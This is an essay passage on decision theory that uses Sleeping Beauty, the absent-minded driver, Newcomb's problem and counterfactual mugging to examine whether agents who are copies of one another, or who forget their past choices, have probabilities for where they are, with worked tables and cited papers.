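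The failure doesn't depend on impossible consequences. Someone could receive £1/n in any state, if we ignore the practical limits of currency, so the problem would remain even if Savage excluded every act with a consequence in a state where it can't occur. The impossible omelets don't cause the failure either. An act that produces a six-egg omelet from a rotten egg can have just one or two consequences, and Wakker reports that dominance always holds between acts with finitely many consequences. This is because two such acts can differ by only finitely many sizes of improvement. If one act is better throughout an event with positive probability, at least one of these improvements also has positive probability, and it raises the expected utility.

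Li's argument therefore doesn't count against impossible acts in particular. It does weaken one defence of them, that a rational agent should be able to rank every function from states to consequences, because ranking them all in Savage's way can violate dominance even when every consequence is possible. Gaifman and Liu's theory avoids both problems. It never requires a consequence in a state where that consequence can't occur, and it leaves out acts with infinitely many consequences.

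## Sleeping Beauty and copies that must choose alike

Savage's states are facts outside the agent's control, such as whether an egg is rotten. For the forgetful agent in the two-day example, Monday and Tuesday aren't alternatives, even though what day it is seems to be such a fact, because the agent wakes on both days with the same evidence. Using Sleeping Beauty as their example, Steiner and Kosoy disagreed about whether such an agent can have a probability that today is Monday.

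### Halfers and thirders

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

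*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes the two usual answers from a 2000 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. "Halfers" say 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga defended 1/3, David Lewis defended 1/2 in reply, and philosophers still disagree.

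The two camps also disagree about the day. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out their probabilities:

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Halfers and thirders both divide the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. A halfer therefore gives Monday a probability of 3/4, and a thirder gives it 2/3.

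### The exchange

Kosoy began by saying that "what day is it?" has no meaning for Beauty after tails, because identical copies of her exist on different days and she is on all of those days at once. In this view, only questions about what she should do have answers.

Steiner replied with Savage's theorem. In his examples of the bet and the match, Beauty prefers some results to others, and the result of her action depends on the day. Steiner concluded that if her preferences are consistent, she has a probability for the day. He added that ordinary people also assign probabilities to what day it is, even though it is physically possible that someone has duplicated them.

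Kosoy denied that the result depends on the day. She took the outcome to be the state of the whole multiverse, which Beauty's choice affects on several days at once. Steiner accepted this as one way to apply Savage's theory. If an outcome is a whole universe, Beauty chooses between policies, and the coin toss is the only event that affects what they lead to. But he thought it equally valid to take the outcome to be a bet won, lost or declined today. Accepting then leads to a win on Monday and a loss on Tuesday, so the day is an event and has a probability.

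Kosoy answered that if the states are Monday and Tuesday, Savage's acts include one that wins the bet on Monday and declines it on Tuesday. To perform a similar act in the omelet problem, John would have to see through an eggshell. Beauty would have to choose differently in two situations she cannot tell apart, which Kosoy called a "blatantly inconsistent" counterfactual. Savage's theorem requires values for such cases, and Kosoy said there may be several ways to supply them or none.

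Steiner answered that a sum over local properties already supplies these values. He also thought the values of causally inaccessible outcomes would never affect a decision. Kosoy replied with a numerical example in which different additive extensions gave different probabilities.

### Dividing one unit of utility between two copies

The example in *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals* leaves out the coin. Two copies always exist and always choose alike, with U(AA) = 0 and U(BB) = 1. The first letter is the first copy's choice. Kosoy gave only the results, but we can derive them by writing the total as a weighted average,

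U(xy) = p·v(x) + (1 − p)·v(y),

where v(A) = 0, v(B) = 1 and p is the first copy's weight. Then U(BA) = p and U(AB) = 1 − p, so anyone who chooses values for the two inaccessible outcomes has also chosen the weights. The first two rows below are Kosoy's, and the third is added:

| U(AB) | U(BA) | First copy's weight | Second copy's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% | 70% |
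| 1.2 | −0.2 | −20% | 120% |

All three rows are additive, because the two missing values add up to 1, which leaves one number free.

The numbers in the last row can't be probabilities, since a probability is never negative. The first copy's choice of B lowers the total by 0.2, and the second copy's choice of B raises it by 1.2. Savage requires consequences to keep the same ranking in every state, but here B is better than A for one copy and worse for the other.

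Even the 30/70 row can also be read as giving the copies equal probability, with B worth 0.6 to the first and 1.4 to the second, because half of each gives the same 0.3 and 0.7. As with food on cold and hot days, we can call the weights probabilities only if we assume that B has the same utility in both places. Kosoy noted a related mismatch between Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities together, and her example, where the utilities are already given.

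With three actions, an additive extension can fail to give probabilities even if neither copy's scores are negative. Suppose the totals for AA, BB and CC are 0, 1 and 2, and we divide them like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second copy | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total if both choose it | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first copy's scores rank B above C, while the second copy's rank C above B. No single utility function can produce both rankings, whatever positive weights are used. Adding the two copies' scores still gives a value for each of the nine combinations of choices. The best is BC, where the first copy chooses B and the second chooses C, with a value of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, but copies that must choose alike can't bring it about.

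Other ways of dividing the same totals do give probabilities. If the first copy scores B at 0.3 and C at 0.6, the second scores them at 0.7 and 1.4, and the weights are again 30 and 70 per cent. This works only if each copy scores C exactly twice as high as B, as the totals do. If one copy scores B at 0.5 and C at 1.4, and the other scores them at 0.5 and 0.6, both rank C first, but the ratio of their scores differs, so the division doesn't give probabilities. With three actions, two numbers are free, and only a narrow set of choices for them gives probabilities.

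### When the missing values affect the choice

If Beauty compares whole policies, Steiner is right that the missing values can't affect what she does. In Kosoy's example, her only policies are to always choose A, which is worth 0, or to always choose B, which is worth 1. Always choosing B is better under every extension, including the one with a negative weight.

Causal decision theory changes one copy's choice while holding the other's fixed, so it uses the missing values. It also needs a probability q that the agent is the first copy. (*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) lists these as two separate ingredients, a way of forming beliefs about where one is and a decision theory.) If U(BA) = t, choosing B instead of A adds t when the agent is the first copy and 1 − t when it is the second. The expected gain is

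q·t + (1 − q)(1 − t).

If q = 1/2, this gain equals 1/2 for every t, and B is always better. If q = 0.9, the gain is 0.5 for the first row of Kosoy's table and 0.34 for the second, but −0.06 for the third. In that third case, the agent and its copy both choose A, although both would do better with B. So the missing values cancel only because the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either copy. They didn't cancel in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, where each agent cares about its own payoff and knows which choice is its own.

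This probability q is different from the weights in Kosoy's example, and Newcomb's problem shows how much they can differ. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Some philosophers suggest that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent should allow that it may be the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even under causal decision theory.

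If utility is proportional to money, then utility in Newcomb's problem is a sum over the two copies. One-boxing by the simulation adds $1,000,000, and one-boxing by the real agent costs $1,000. As shares of the $999,000 difference between the two accessible outcomes, these are about 1.001 and −0.001, so the problem has the same structure as the row with a negative weight. Because a probability can't be negative, these weights can't be the agent's probabilities of being each copy. They describe how much each copy's choice contributes, and the agent can still think it equally likely to be either copy.

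In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves a more general result for Sleeping Beauty. He calls a game additive if, for each result of the coin toss, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and her payout is a sum over her wakings. In every such game, a thirder who follows causal decision theory maximizes her expected total payout as calculated on Sunday. This holds because a thirder gives each waking a probability proportional to that of the coin result that leads to it. When she weights an action's gains by these probabilities and adds them up, she gets the expected total calculated on Sunday, divided by a number her choice can't affect.

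Halfers can make the wrong choice in one of Conitzer's games, where Beauty gets 3 for choosing Left at a heads waking and 2 for choosing Right at each tails waking. On Sunday, the expected payoff is 3/2 for always choosing Left and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 for always choosing Right. When Beauty wakes, a thirder compares 3 × 1/3 = 1 for Left with 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for Right and chooses Right, but a halfer compares 3 × 1/2 = 3/2 with 2 × 1/2 = 1 and chooses Left.

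A halfer can avoid this mistake by following evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what to expect given that one takes it. If she chooses Right, she expects to choose it at both tails wakings, so she counts 4 for tails and calculates an expected payout of 2. But a thirder who reasons this way counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payout. If Conitzer raises the payout for Left from 3 to 5, the thirder calculates 5/3 for Left and 8/3 for Right. She therefore chooses Right, although on Sunday Left is worth 5/2 and Right is worth 2. Conitzer adds that evidential halfers also fail in some additive games, where their choice at one waking is evidence about their choice at a similar but distinguishable waking.

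Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. Once awake, she might have no reason to care about the expected payout calculated on Sunday, and a committed halfer can accept that her beliefs sometimes lower it.

### What causal information adds

Steiner's worry about neglecting causal information concerned what to call an event. We can test it by asking how the copies' choices could produce Kosoy's totals. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days, and on Wednesday the researchers may give her a prize worth 1. Each of these rules gives U(AA) = 0 and U(BB) = 1:

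| Beauty gets the prize if | U(AB) | U(BA) |
|---|---|---|
| she chose B on Monday | 0 | 1 |
| she chose B on Tuesday | 1 | 0 |
| she chose B on a day picked by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| she chose B on a day picked by lot, with a 30% chance of Monday | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| she chose B on both days | 0 | 0 |

The rule determines the missing values, as with the match on Monday, and also whether U is a sum. U is additive under the first four rules but has an interaction of 1 under the last. Someone who required additivity and chose 0.5 for each missing value would be wrong about four of the five games.

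The table also supports Kosoy, because the accessible values are the same in all five games. Even when Beauty knows the rule, the weights needn't equal her probabilities for what day it is. Under the fourth rule, Monday's choice has a weight of 30 per cent. But the lottery affects neither when she wakes nor what she sees, so it gives her no reason to think a calendar is more likely to show "Tuesday" than "Monday".

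Steiner's own examples work better because their consequences happen on a particular day and can count the same on either day. Suppose switching on the television costs Beauty c each day, and seeing Monday's match is worth 1. If she always switches it on, she gains 1 − 2c over two days, so she should if c is less than 1/2. She would reach the same decision by giving Monday a probability of 1/2 and comparing an expected benefit of 1/2 with a cost of c. In this example, the weights agree with a sensible belief about the day because a cost on Monday counts as much as the same cost on Tuesday.

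We can measure the local utility of money on each day without asking Beauty to choose differently in identical situations. The researchers offer her a bet that pays £1 if it is Monday. If she accepts on both days, she gets £1 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. A bet that pays £1 if it is Tuesday has the opposite result. These combinations of payments are accessible because the payments can differ between days even when her choices match. Kosoy's missing values are for combinations of choices, which no bet of this kind can make accessible.

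The causal information that matters here is where rewards come from, but the LessWrong post *more marbles and sleeping beauty* considers the causes of Beauty's wakings. It compares causal diagrams that differ in whether the day is a variable separate from the coin and whether sleeping through Tuesday counts as an event. Before the experiment, Beauty gives sleeping through Tuesday a probability of 1/2, which rules out one of the diagrams, according to the post. Another diagram gives heads a probability of 1/3 without making the day a separate cause. A diagram of the wakings can help Beauty form beliefs about the coin, but it doesn't show how much Monday's choice contributes to a prize on Wednesday.

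Steiner therefore showed that if Beauty starts with local utilities that are the same on each day, the day can serve as an event in Savage's sense, and the values Kosoy asked for follow. Kosoy showed that the totals for accessible outcomes don't determine those values, and that the resulting weights depend on the utility function. This refutes the claim that Savage's theorem alone gives Beauty a probability for the day. The question "what day is it?" may still be meaningful, because she might have reasons for an answer that don't involve her choices.

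*Fundamentals of kicking anthropic butt*, another LessWrong post, offers such a reason. Once Beauty is awake, she is in exactly one of three possible situations, and the post argues that she has no information favouring any of them, so each should get probability 1/3. A halfer would reply that her knowledge that the coin was fair is such information. A commenter compares Beauty to a bookmaker whose faulty software pays one kind of winning bet twice. The bookmaker should offer worse odds on that bet, but the fault doesn't make the result more likely.

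Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks how Beauty should update her beliefs, given that after tails she will lose whatever she learned on Monday. After tails, her Monday and Tuesday copies follow the same updating rule, so Schwarz suggests that in one version of the problem the answer may depend on whether we assess her choice of rule by causal or evidential decision theory.

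### What Beauty should pay for a ticket

Armstrong asks what Beauty should do without first deciding what she should believe. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is proportional to money, and she has to decide the highest price x she would pay. Since she can't tell the wakings apart, she buys at all of them or at none.

Suppose she adds up the gains of all her copies. If she buys, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, so her expected gain on Sunday is

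½·(−x) + ½·2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive if x is less than 2/3. If she averages over the copies instead, two gains of 1 − x count as only one. Her expected gain is then ½·(−x) + ½·(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should pay up to 1/2.

Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to the policy she then considers best. No one can make that commitment in a variant where a coin flip determines whether one person or two are created, because neither exists before the flip. For this case, *Anthropic Decision Theory III* adds an axiom that identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences must decide as a single agent would if it controlled all their choices at once. If we accept the axiom, we don't need to assign a value to "one copy buys and the other doesn't", though a causal decision theorist could reject it.

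Selfish copies can also reach either price. To describe them, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, and either is equally likely to be the only one after heads. From Sleeping Beauty's point of view, the results of buying are:

| | Heads, Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over copies | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
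| Average over copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Selfish, cares only about her own body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Selfish, cares about whoever exists after heads | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The columns before the price have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The third agent's expected gain is half the first agent's, so both have the same highest price. The second and fourth agents have identical results. To extend his method to selfish copies, Armstrong has to assume that agents decide alike when their possible joint choices and the resulting utilities are the same.

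The average depends on whom Beauty includes. If she also averages over n other people who aren't in the experiment, buying tickets at price x changes the average by −x/(1 + n) on heads and 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) on tails. The most she will pay is 1/2 when n = 0 and 4/7 when n = 1, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows.

The ticket prices match the probabilities that thirders and halfers give. If Beauty sums, an extra £1 at any of the three wakings adds 1/2 to her expected utility, because each waking happens on only one result of a fair coin. The wakings therefore have equal weights of 1/3, which are the thirder's probabilities. If she averages, an extra £1 at a tails waking adds only 1/4, so the weights are 1/2 for the heads waking and 1/4 for each tails waking, which are the halfer's probabilities. Either way, the highest price she will pay is the combined weight of the tails wakings.

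Kosoy's free number doesn't affect these prices. Suppose the Beauty who sums keeps her totals of 0 and 2(1 − x) on tails, but we attribute 30 per cent of the difference to Monday's choice and 70 per cent to Tuesday's. The weights become 1/3 for heads, 1/5 for Monday on tails and 7/15 for Tuesday on tails. Monday's combined weight falls from 2/3 to 8/15, but the weight of heads is still 1/3, so she still pays up to 2/3 for a ticket. An additive extension can only move weight between Monday and Tuesday on tails. To change the price, we have to change the value of an accessible outcome, as Beauty does when she averages instead of summing.

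How she combines the copies' results also matters for a well-known Dutch book argument against halfers. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Abramowitz describes one from Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins slightly more than £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that wins slightly more than £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. A halfer who judges each bet separately accepts them all, and she loses about £5 whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 10 − 10).

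Armstrong objects that such arguments assume something about how much the copies value each other. If Beauty averages the results of the waking bets, she counts −£10 for tails instead of −£20 and considers herself £5 ahead. But if both copies bet from one bank account, the account will still be £5 lower on Wednesday. Averaging makes more sense when the copies are separate people with their own money.

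Abramowitz rejects another assumption, that Beauty should maximize her expected winnings at all. In his version, she bets a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. After tails, her wealth is multiplied by (1 + b)², so the contributions of the two bets multiply and don't add. If she maximizes expected wealth, she bets everything each time, and sooner or later a series of such experiments will bankrupt her. Abramowitz therefore has her maximize the long-run growth of her wealth, which means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth:

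½ log(1 − b) + ½·2 log(1 + b).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per bet, and the best fraction is b = 1/3. A thirder who considers each waking separately weights the two logarithms by their probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. This is the same formula multiplied by 2/3, so she also bets a third of her wealth. A halfer who judges each bet separately weights both logarithms by 1/2 and bets nothing.

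## Rewards that depend on how separate choices combine

Two copies that must follow the same policy can still act differently if each has its own random device. Suppose each copy chooses B with probability q, independently of the other. All four combinations are then accessible, and the policy's expected utility is

(1 − q)²U(AA) + q(1 − q)[U(AB) + U(BA)] + q²U(BB).

When we multiply this out, the coefficient of q² is the interaction. If U is additive, that term vanishes and U(AB) + U(BA) equals U(AA) + U(BB), which leaves

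(1 − q)U(AA) + qU(BB).

This is linear in q, so one of the endpoints is at least as good as any value in between. The copies can therefore do no better by randomising than by always choosing whichever of A and B has the higher total.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, distinguish two ways of randomising. An agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose a fixed policy gets an average of what those policies would give, which can't beat the best of them. An agent that tosses afresh at each decision can sometimes do better, but only if it may face the same situation twice in one course of events without being able to tell, which they call absentmindedness. Their proof uses a payoff of 1 for a single course of events that requires different actions in the same situation, and 0 for everything else. A fixed policy always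 takes the same action in that situation, so it can't earn the 1, but an agent that gives each action some chance at every decision might.

### What the devices reveal

Kosoy claimed in *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals* that independent sources of randomness remove the ambiguity about AB and BA, because all the counterfactuals become "legal". We can test this on the example with U(AA) = 0 and U(BB) = 1. Choosing B with probability q has expected utility q whether AB and BA are worth 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 each, so we can't tell from the agent's choice among these policies which pair of values it has.

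The agent's choices can show the sum of the two values, U(AB) + U(BA). A policy in which each copy tosses its own fair coin has an expected utility of (U(AA) + U(AB) + U(BA) + U(BB))/4, while one in which both copies read the same coin has an expected utility of (U(AA) + U(BB))/2. If the agent is indifferent between these policies, the interaction is zero, so with separate devices we can check additivity instead of assuming it.

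To learn how the sum divides between AB and BA, we need devices that treat the copies differently. Suppose the first copy's coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the second copy's 70 per cent, and neither copy knows which coin it has. "Choose B on heads" leads to AB with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and to BA with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. "Choose B on tails" swaps these two probabilities and leaves those of AA and BB at 0.21 each. If AB is worth 0.7 and BA 0.3, the first policy is worth 0.58 and the second 0.42. If AB and BA are worth 0.5 each, both policies are worth 0.5.

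Kosoy's claim holds if the utilities are given in advance, as they are in the example. Once AB and BA can happen, the agent's utility function has to assign them values, so a theorist can no longer choose those values freely. The claim doesn't hold if we have to infer the utilities from what identical copies with identical devices choose. Kosoy also conceded that the weights still depend on the utility function. The usual statement of Sleeping Beauty doesn't specify a utility function, so the puzzle remains ambiguous even with random devices.

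### Paying the copies to differ

Steiner's game gives a utility of 1 if the choices are AB or BA and 0 if they match. The interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the expected utility is 2q(1 − q). The best policy, q = 1/2, has an expected utility of 1/2, while copies without random devices always get 0.

In an additive game, we could measure a copy's weight by how much its choice added to the total. Here that amount depends on what the other copy chooses. Switching the first copy from A to B adds 1 if the other chooses A and subtracts 1 if the other chooses B, so the average change is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. At the best policy this average is zero for both copies, so we can't use it to calculate percentage weights.

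The same difficulty arises whenever the best q lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the copies' average contributions didn't add up to zero at that value, a small change in q would improve the result. Steiner agreed that playing this game well doesn't require acting as if one had a probability for what day it is, and he named the absent-minded driver as the standard example of the problem.

### The absent-minded driver

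In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

| | Would leave at second exit | Would continue at second exit |
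|---|---|---|
| Leaves at first exit | 0 | 0 |
| Continues at first exit | 4 | 1 |

The top row includes a choice that he never gets to make, but its value is 0 either way. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The interaction is 0 + 1 − 0 − 4 = −3. Always leaving is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3.

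Suppose he has no random device and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now wants to abandon the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

The conflict remains if he uses a random device to choose. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60 per cent of the exits he sees are first exits. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the general rule, generalised thirding, in which the probability of being at a place is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to all the places that look the same. A halfer splits each trip's probability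 equally among its visits, which gives the first exit 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein describe both rules and say they have no firm view about which is right.

Even with thirder beliefs, what he should do depends on what he takes himself to be changing:

| What he changes at an exit | Stable probability of continuing | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, he follows the best plan | 0.67 | 1.33 |
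| Only the present choice | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| His choice at both exits, with his belief about where he is held fixed | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| His choice at both exits, and his belief with it | 0.53 | 1.28 |

In the second row, he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test. Aumann, Hart and Perry think it is the right test, and conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox.

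In the third row, he assumes that he will make the same decision at the other exit. If he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit, his best choice is to continue with probability 1/3, which is inconsistent with that belief. His choice and belief are consistent only when he continues with probability 4/9 and gives a probability of 9/13 to being at the first exit.

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) avoids the conflict by treating the driver as two agents, with chance deciding who acts first. Piccione and Rubinstein's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) objects that this changes the problem. One agent could always leave and the other always continue, which gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 2. The original driver can't achieve this, for the same reason that copies without separate devices can't produce AB.

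In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the paradox depends on thirder beliefs. A halfer who lets his belief change with his policy gives each complete trip the same probability at an exit as he did in the bar. He therefore calculates 4p − 3p² in both places and keeps to p = 2/3. But if he considers changing only his present choice, halfer beliefs make continuing worth 5/3 and exiting worth 4/3, so he would depart from the best plan.

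These drivers all have the same utilities, but they give the first exit different probabilities, and the driver who follows the best plan doesn't need to give it one. We also can't recover weights from the contributions of his two choices. Under the best plan, continuing at the first exit adds 2 on average. Continuing at the second lowers his utility from 4 to 1, but he gets there on only two-thirds of his trips, so this contributes −2 and the contributions cancel, as they do in Steiner's game.

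### Defending a probability for where one is

Beliefs can come from sources other than the utility function. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. These payoffs can't be written as a sum of daily scores, but Conitzer considers it uncontroversial that each day has a probability of 1/3.

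Under causal decision theory, she should press Right if she assumes that her other two presses match each other. Pressing Right raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if the others are Left, and from $0 to $100 if they are Right. She therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

In a variant, Beauty plays this game with probability 99 per cent, and otherwise gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, she presses Left and wins more on average. Conitzer concludes that when choices interact, payoffs are a poor guide to which beliefs are correct. His argument also means we can't infer that someone has no probability for the day merely because her payoffs don't reveal one.

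Cooper and colleagues calculate such beliefs from a model of how other choices depend on the agent's own. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with no memory in between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora behaves exactly as if, for each decision, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. The model then contains six simulations and one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a 1/7 probability of being the real one, regardless of her prison sentence.

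The method needs the random choices at different times to be independent, and it can fail if a tiny change in Dorothea's policy makes Theodora's behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues find that in some such cases, no reasonable beliefs about where one is make causal decision theory agree with the best plan.

Bets offer another defence. At each exit, someone offers the driver a ticket that pays £1 if that exit is the first. If he continues with probability 2/3 and adds up his winnings, he gains 1 − x(1 + 2/3) per trip at a price of x, so he should pay up to 0.6. If he averages his winnings over the exits he sees on a trip, he gains ⅓(1 − x) + ⅔(½ − x) = ⅔ − x, so he should pay up to 2/3. The bet yields a number only because it adds a second, simpler reward to the trip, and that number depends on how he combines repeated winnings. Steiner himself described it as a contortion to argue from games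 that someone could have constructed, and Kosoy objected that different games give different probabilities.

Steiner also mentioned Cox's theorem, which shows that any measure of uncertainty satisfying certain consistency conditions can be rescaled into probabilities. Kosoy answered that the theorem must start from a measure of uncertainty, and that there is none here. Using the frequency of 60 per cent as that measure would assume that the driver should count visits rather than trips, which halfers deny.

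A commenter on the LessWrong post *The absent minded driver* raises the more basic objection that "I am at the first exit and not the second" isn't an event, because on some trips the driver is at both. Piccione and Rubinstein also note that Savage's states must be independent of the agent's acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, answer objections like the commenter's by adding time to the states. There are three possible trips with two moments in each, which makes six situations, and the driver is in only one of them at any moment. Seeing an exit rules out only the situation in which he has already left at the first exit. If the two moments start out equally likely, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), the thirder's figure. His belief then changes with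 his policy, as in the last row of the table, and the best p is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

They support this with a Dutch book. In the bar, before setting out, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 gives odds of 2 to 1 that he will avoid the disastrous area. According to Milano and Perea, these odds must double when he sees an exit. Suppose he leaves them unchanged. In the bar, he accepts a bet that wins £15 if he avoids the area and loses £25 if he doesn't. At each exit, he accepts one that loses £10 if he avoids it and wins £21 if he doesn't. If he avoids the area, he reaches two exits, so he makes the second bet twice and loses £5 overall. If he doesn't, he loses £4.

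This is a good argument for doubling the odds on a bet that he settles at every exit, but a weaker one for continuing with probability 0.53. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the calculation counts the trip's result at both exits, although the driver gets home or to the motel only once. Continuing with that probability lowers the trip's value from 1.33 to 1.28.

Milano and Perea also describe a version that fits Savage's theory. The driver considers at which exits his attention might lapse, and he drives past any exit where it does. Planning to leave is best if four times the probability of a lapse at the first exit only, plus the probability of lapses at both, is more than 1. His plan doesn't affect where his attention lapses, so the states are independent of his acts. But Milano and Perea acknowledge that this changes the story, because the original driver notices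 every exit he reaches and only forgets it afterwards.

### Utility over several worlds

Updateless decision theory doesn't require any of these probabilities. In *The absent minded driver*, the agent is an algorithm that receives a random string at each exit. It chooses the rule for mapping strings to actions that gives the trip the highest average payoff over all pairs of strings. This rule leaves the highway for a third of the strings.

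Wei Dai had set out the theory in an earlier LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent cares about a list of programs, each a way the world might work, and some of these programs run the agent's own algorithm. Its utility function has the form U(E_1, E_2, ...), where E_i is the whole history of the i-th program. For each output it could give, the agent estimates how likely each list of histories is, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

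The components here are worlds, and the local properties are their histories. Wei Dai notes that if what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, we can represent its preferences by a probability for each world and a utility function for each world's history. U is then a weighted sum, and the weights act like a prior, the agent's probability distribution before it observes anything.

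Suppose an agent cares about chocolate in two worlds. If its utility U is the total number of bars, an extra bar in either world adds 1, as it would for someone who thought the worlds equally likely and valued chocolate equally in both. If U is instead the product of the numbers of bars in the two worlds, an extra bar in the first adds 4 when the second has four bars and 9 when it has nine, so no fixed weight describes how much the first world matters.

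The difference can reverse a decision in counterfactual mugging, one of Wei Dai's examples. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the two results of the toss count as two worlds.

| | Dollars after heads | Dollars after tails | Average | Product |
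|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 | 0 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

An agent that averages the values of the two worlds will pay even after seeing the coin land heads, because an observation doesn't remove the other world from U. An agent that multiplies the values will refuse. Both agents are updateless, so updateless decision theory alone doesn't determine whether to pay.

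An agent that multiplies the amounts in two worlds still acts, in some choices, as if it has a prior. The product ranks pairs of positive amounts in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, so if the agent knows exactly what each output leads to, it acts like someone with equal probabilities and logarithmic utility. When it is unsure how the programs will run, it no longer acts this way, because it prefers the amounts in the two worlds to be high or low together, which makes no difference to a weighted sum of separate utilities.

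### Quantum branches and emulated clones

Kosoy ended the exchange by applying this to physics. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results produces a branch of the universe for each one. Kosoy said that these branches have well-defined probabilities, while clones made by emulating a brain on a computer don't, because a utility function might not be a sum over clones.

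The two cases differ in three ways. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and these weights match the frequencies that experimenters observe. An agent that reads the result of a measurement also has different evidence in different branches. It can plan to choose A after one result and B after another, so it can achieve combinations such as AB without a random device. And since separated branches have practically no influence on each other, nobody can compare the choices made in two branches and reward a mismatch, as someone could easily do with two clones in Steiner's game.

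But an agent's preferences can connect things that don't affect each other. Someone might want at least one branch to contain a cure for a disease and care much less about whether a second branch does. That utility function has an interaction between branches, however little the branches influence each other. The branches keep their physical weights, but a weighted sum of separate branch utilities no longer represents the agent's preferences. Kosoy's contrast therefore assumes that utility is a sum over branches, which quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee.

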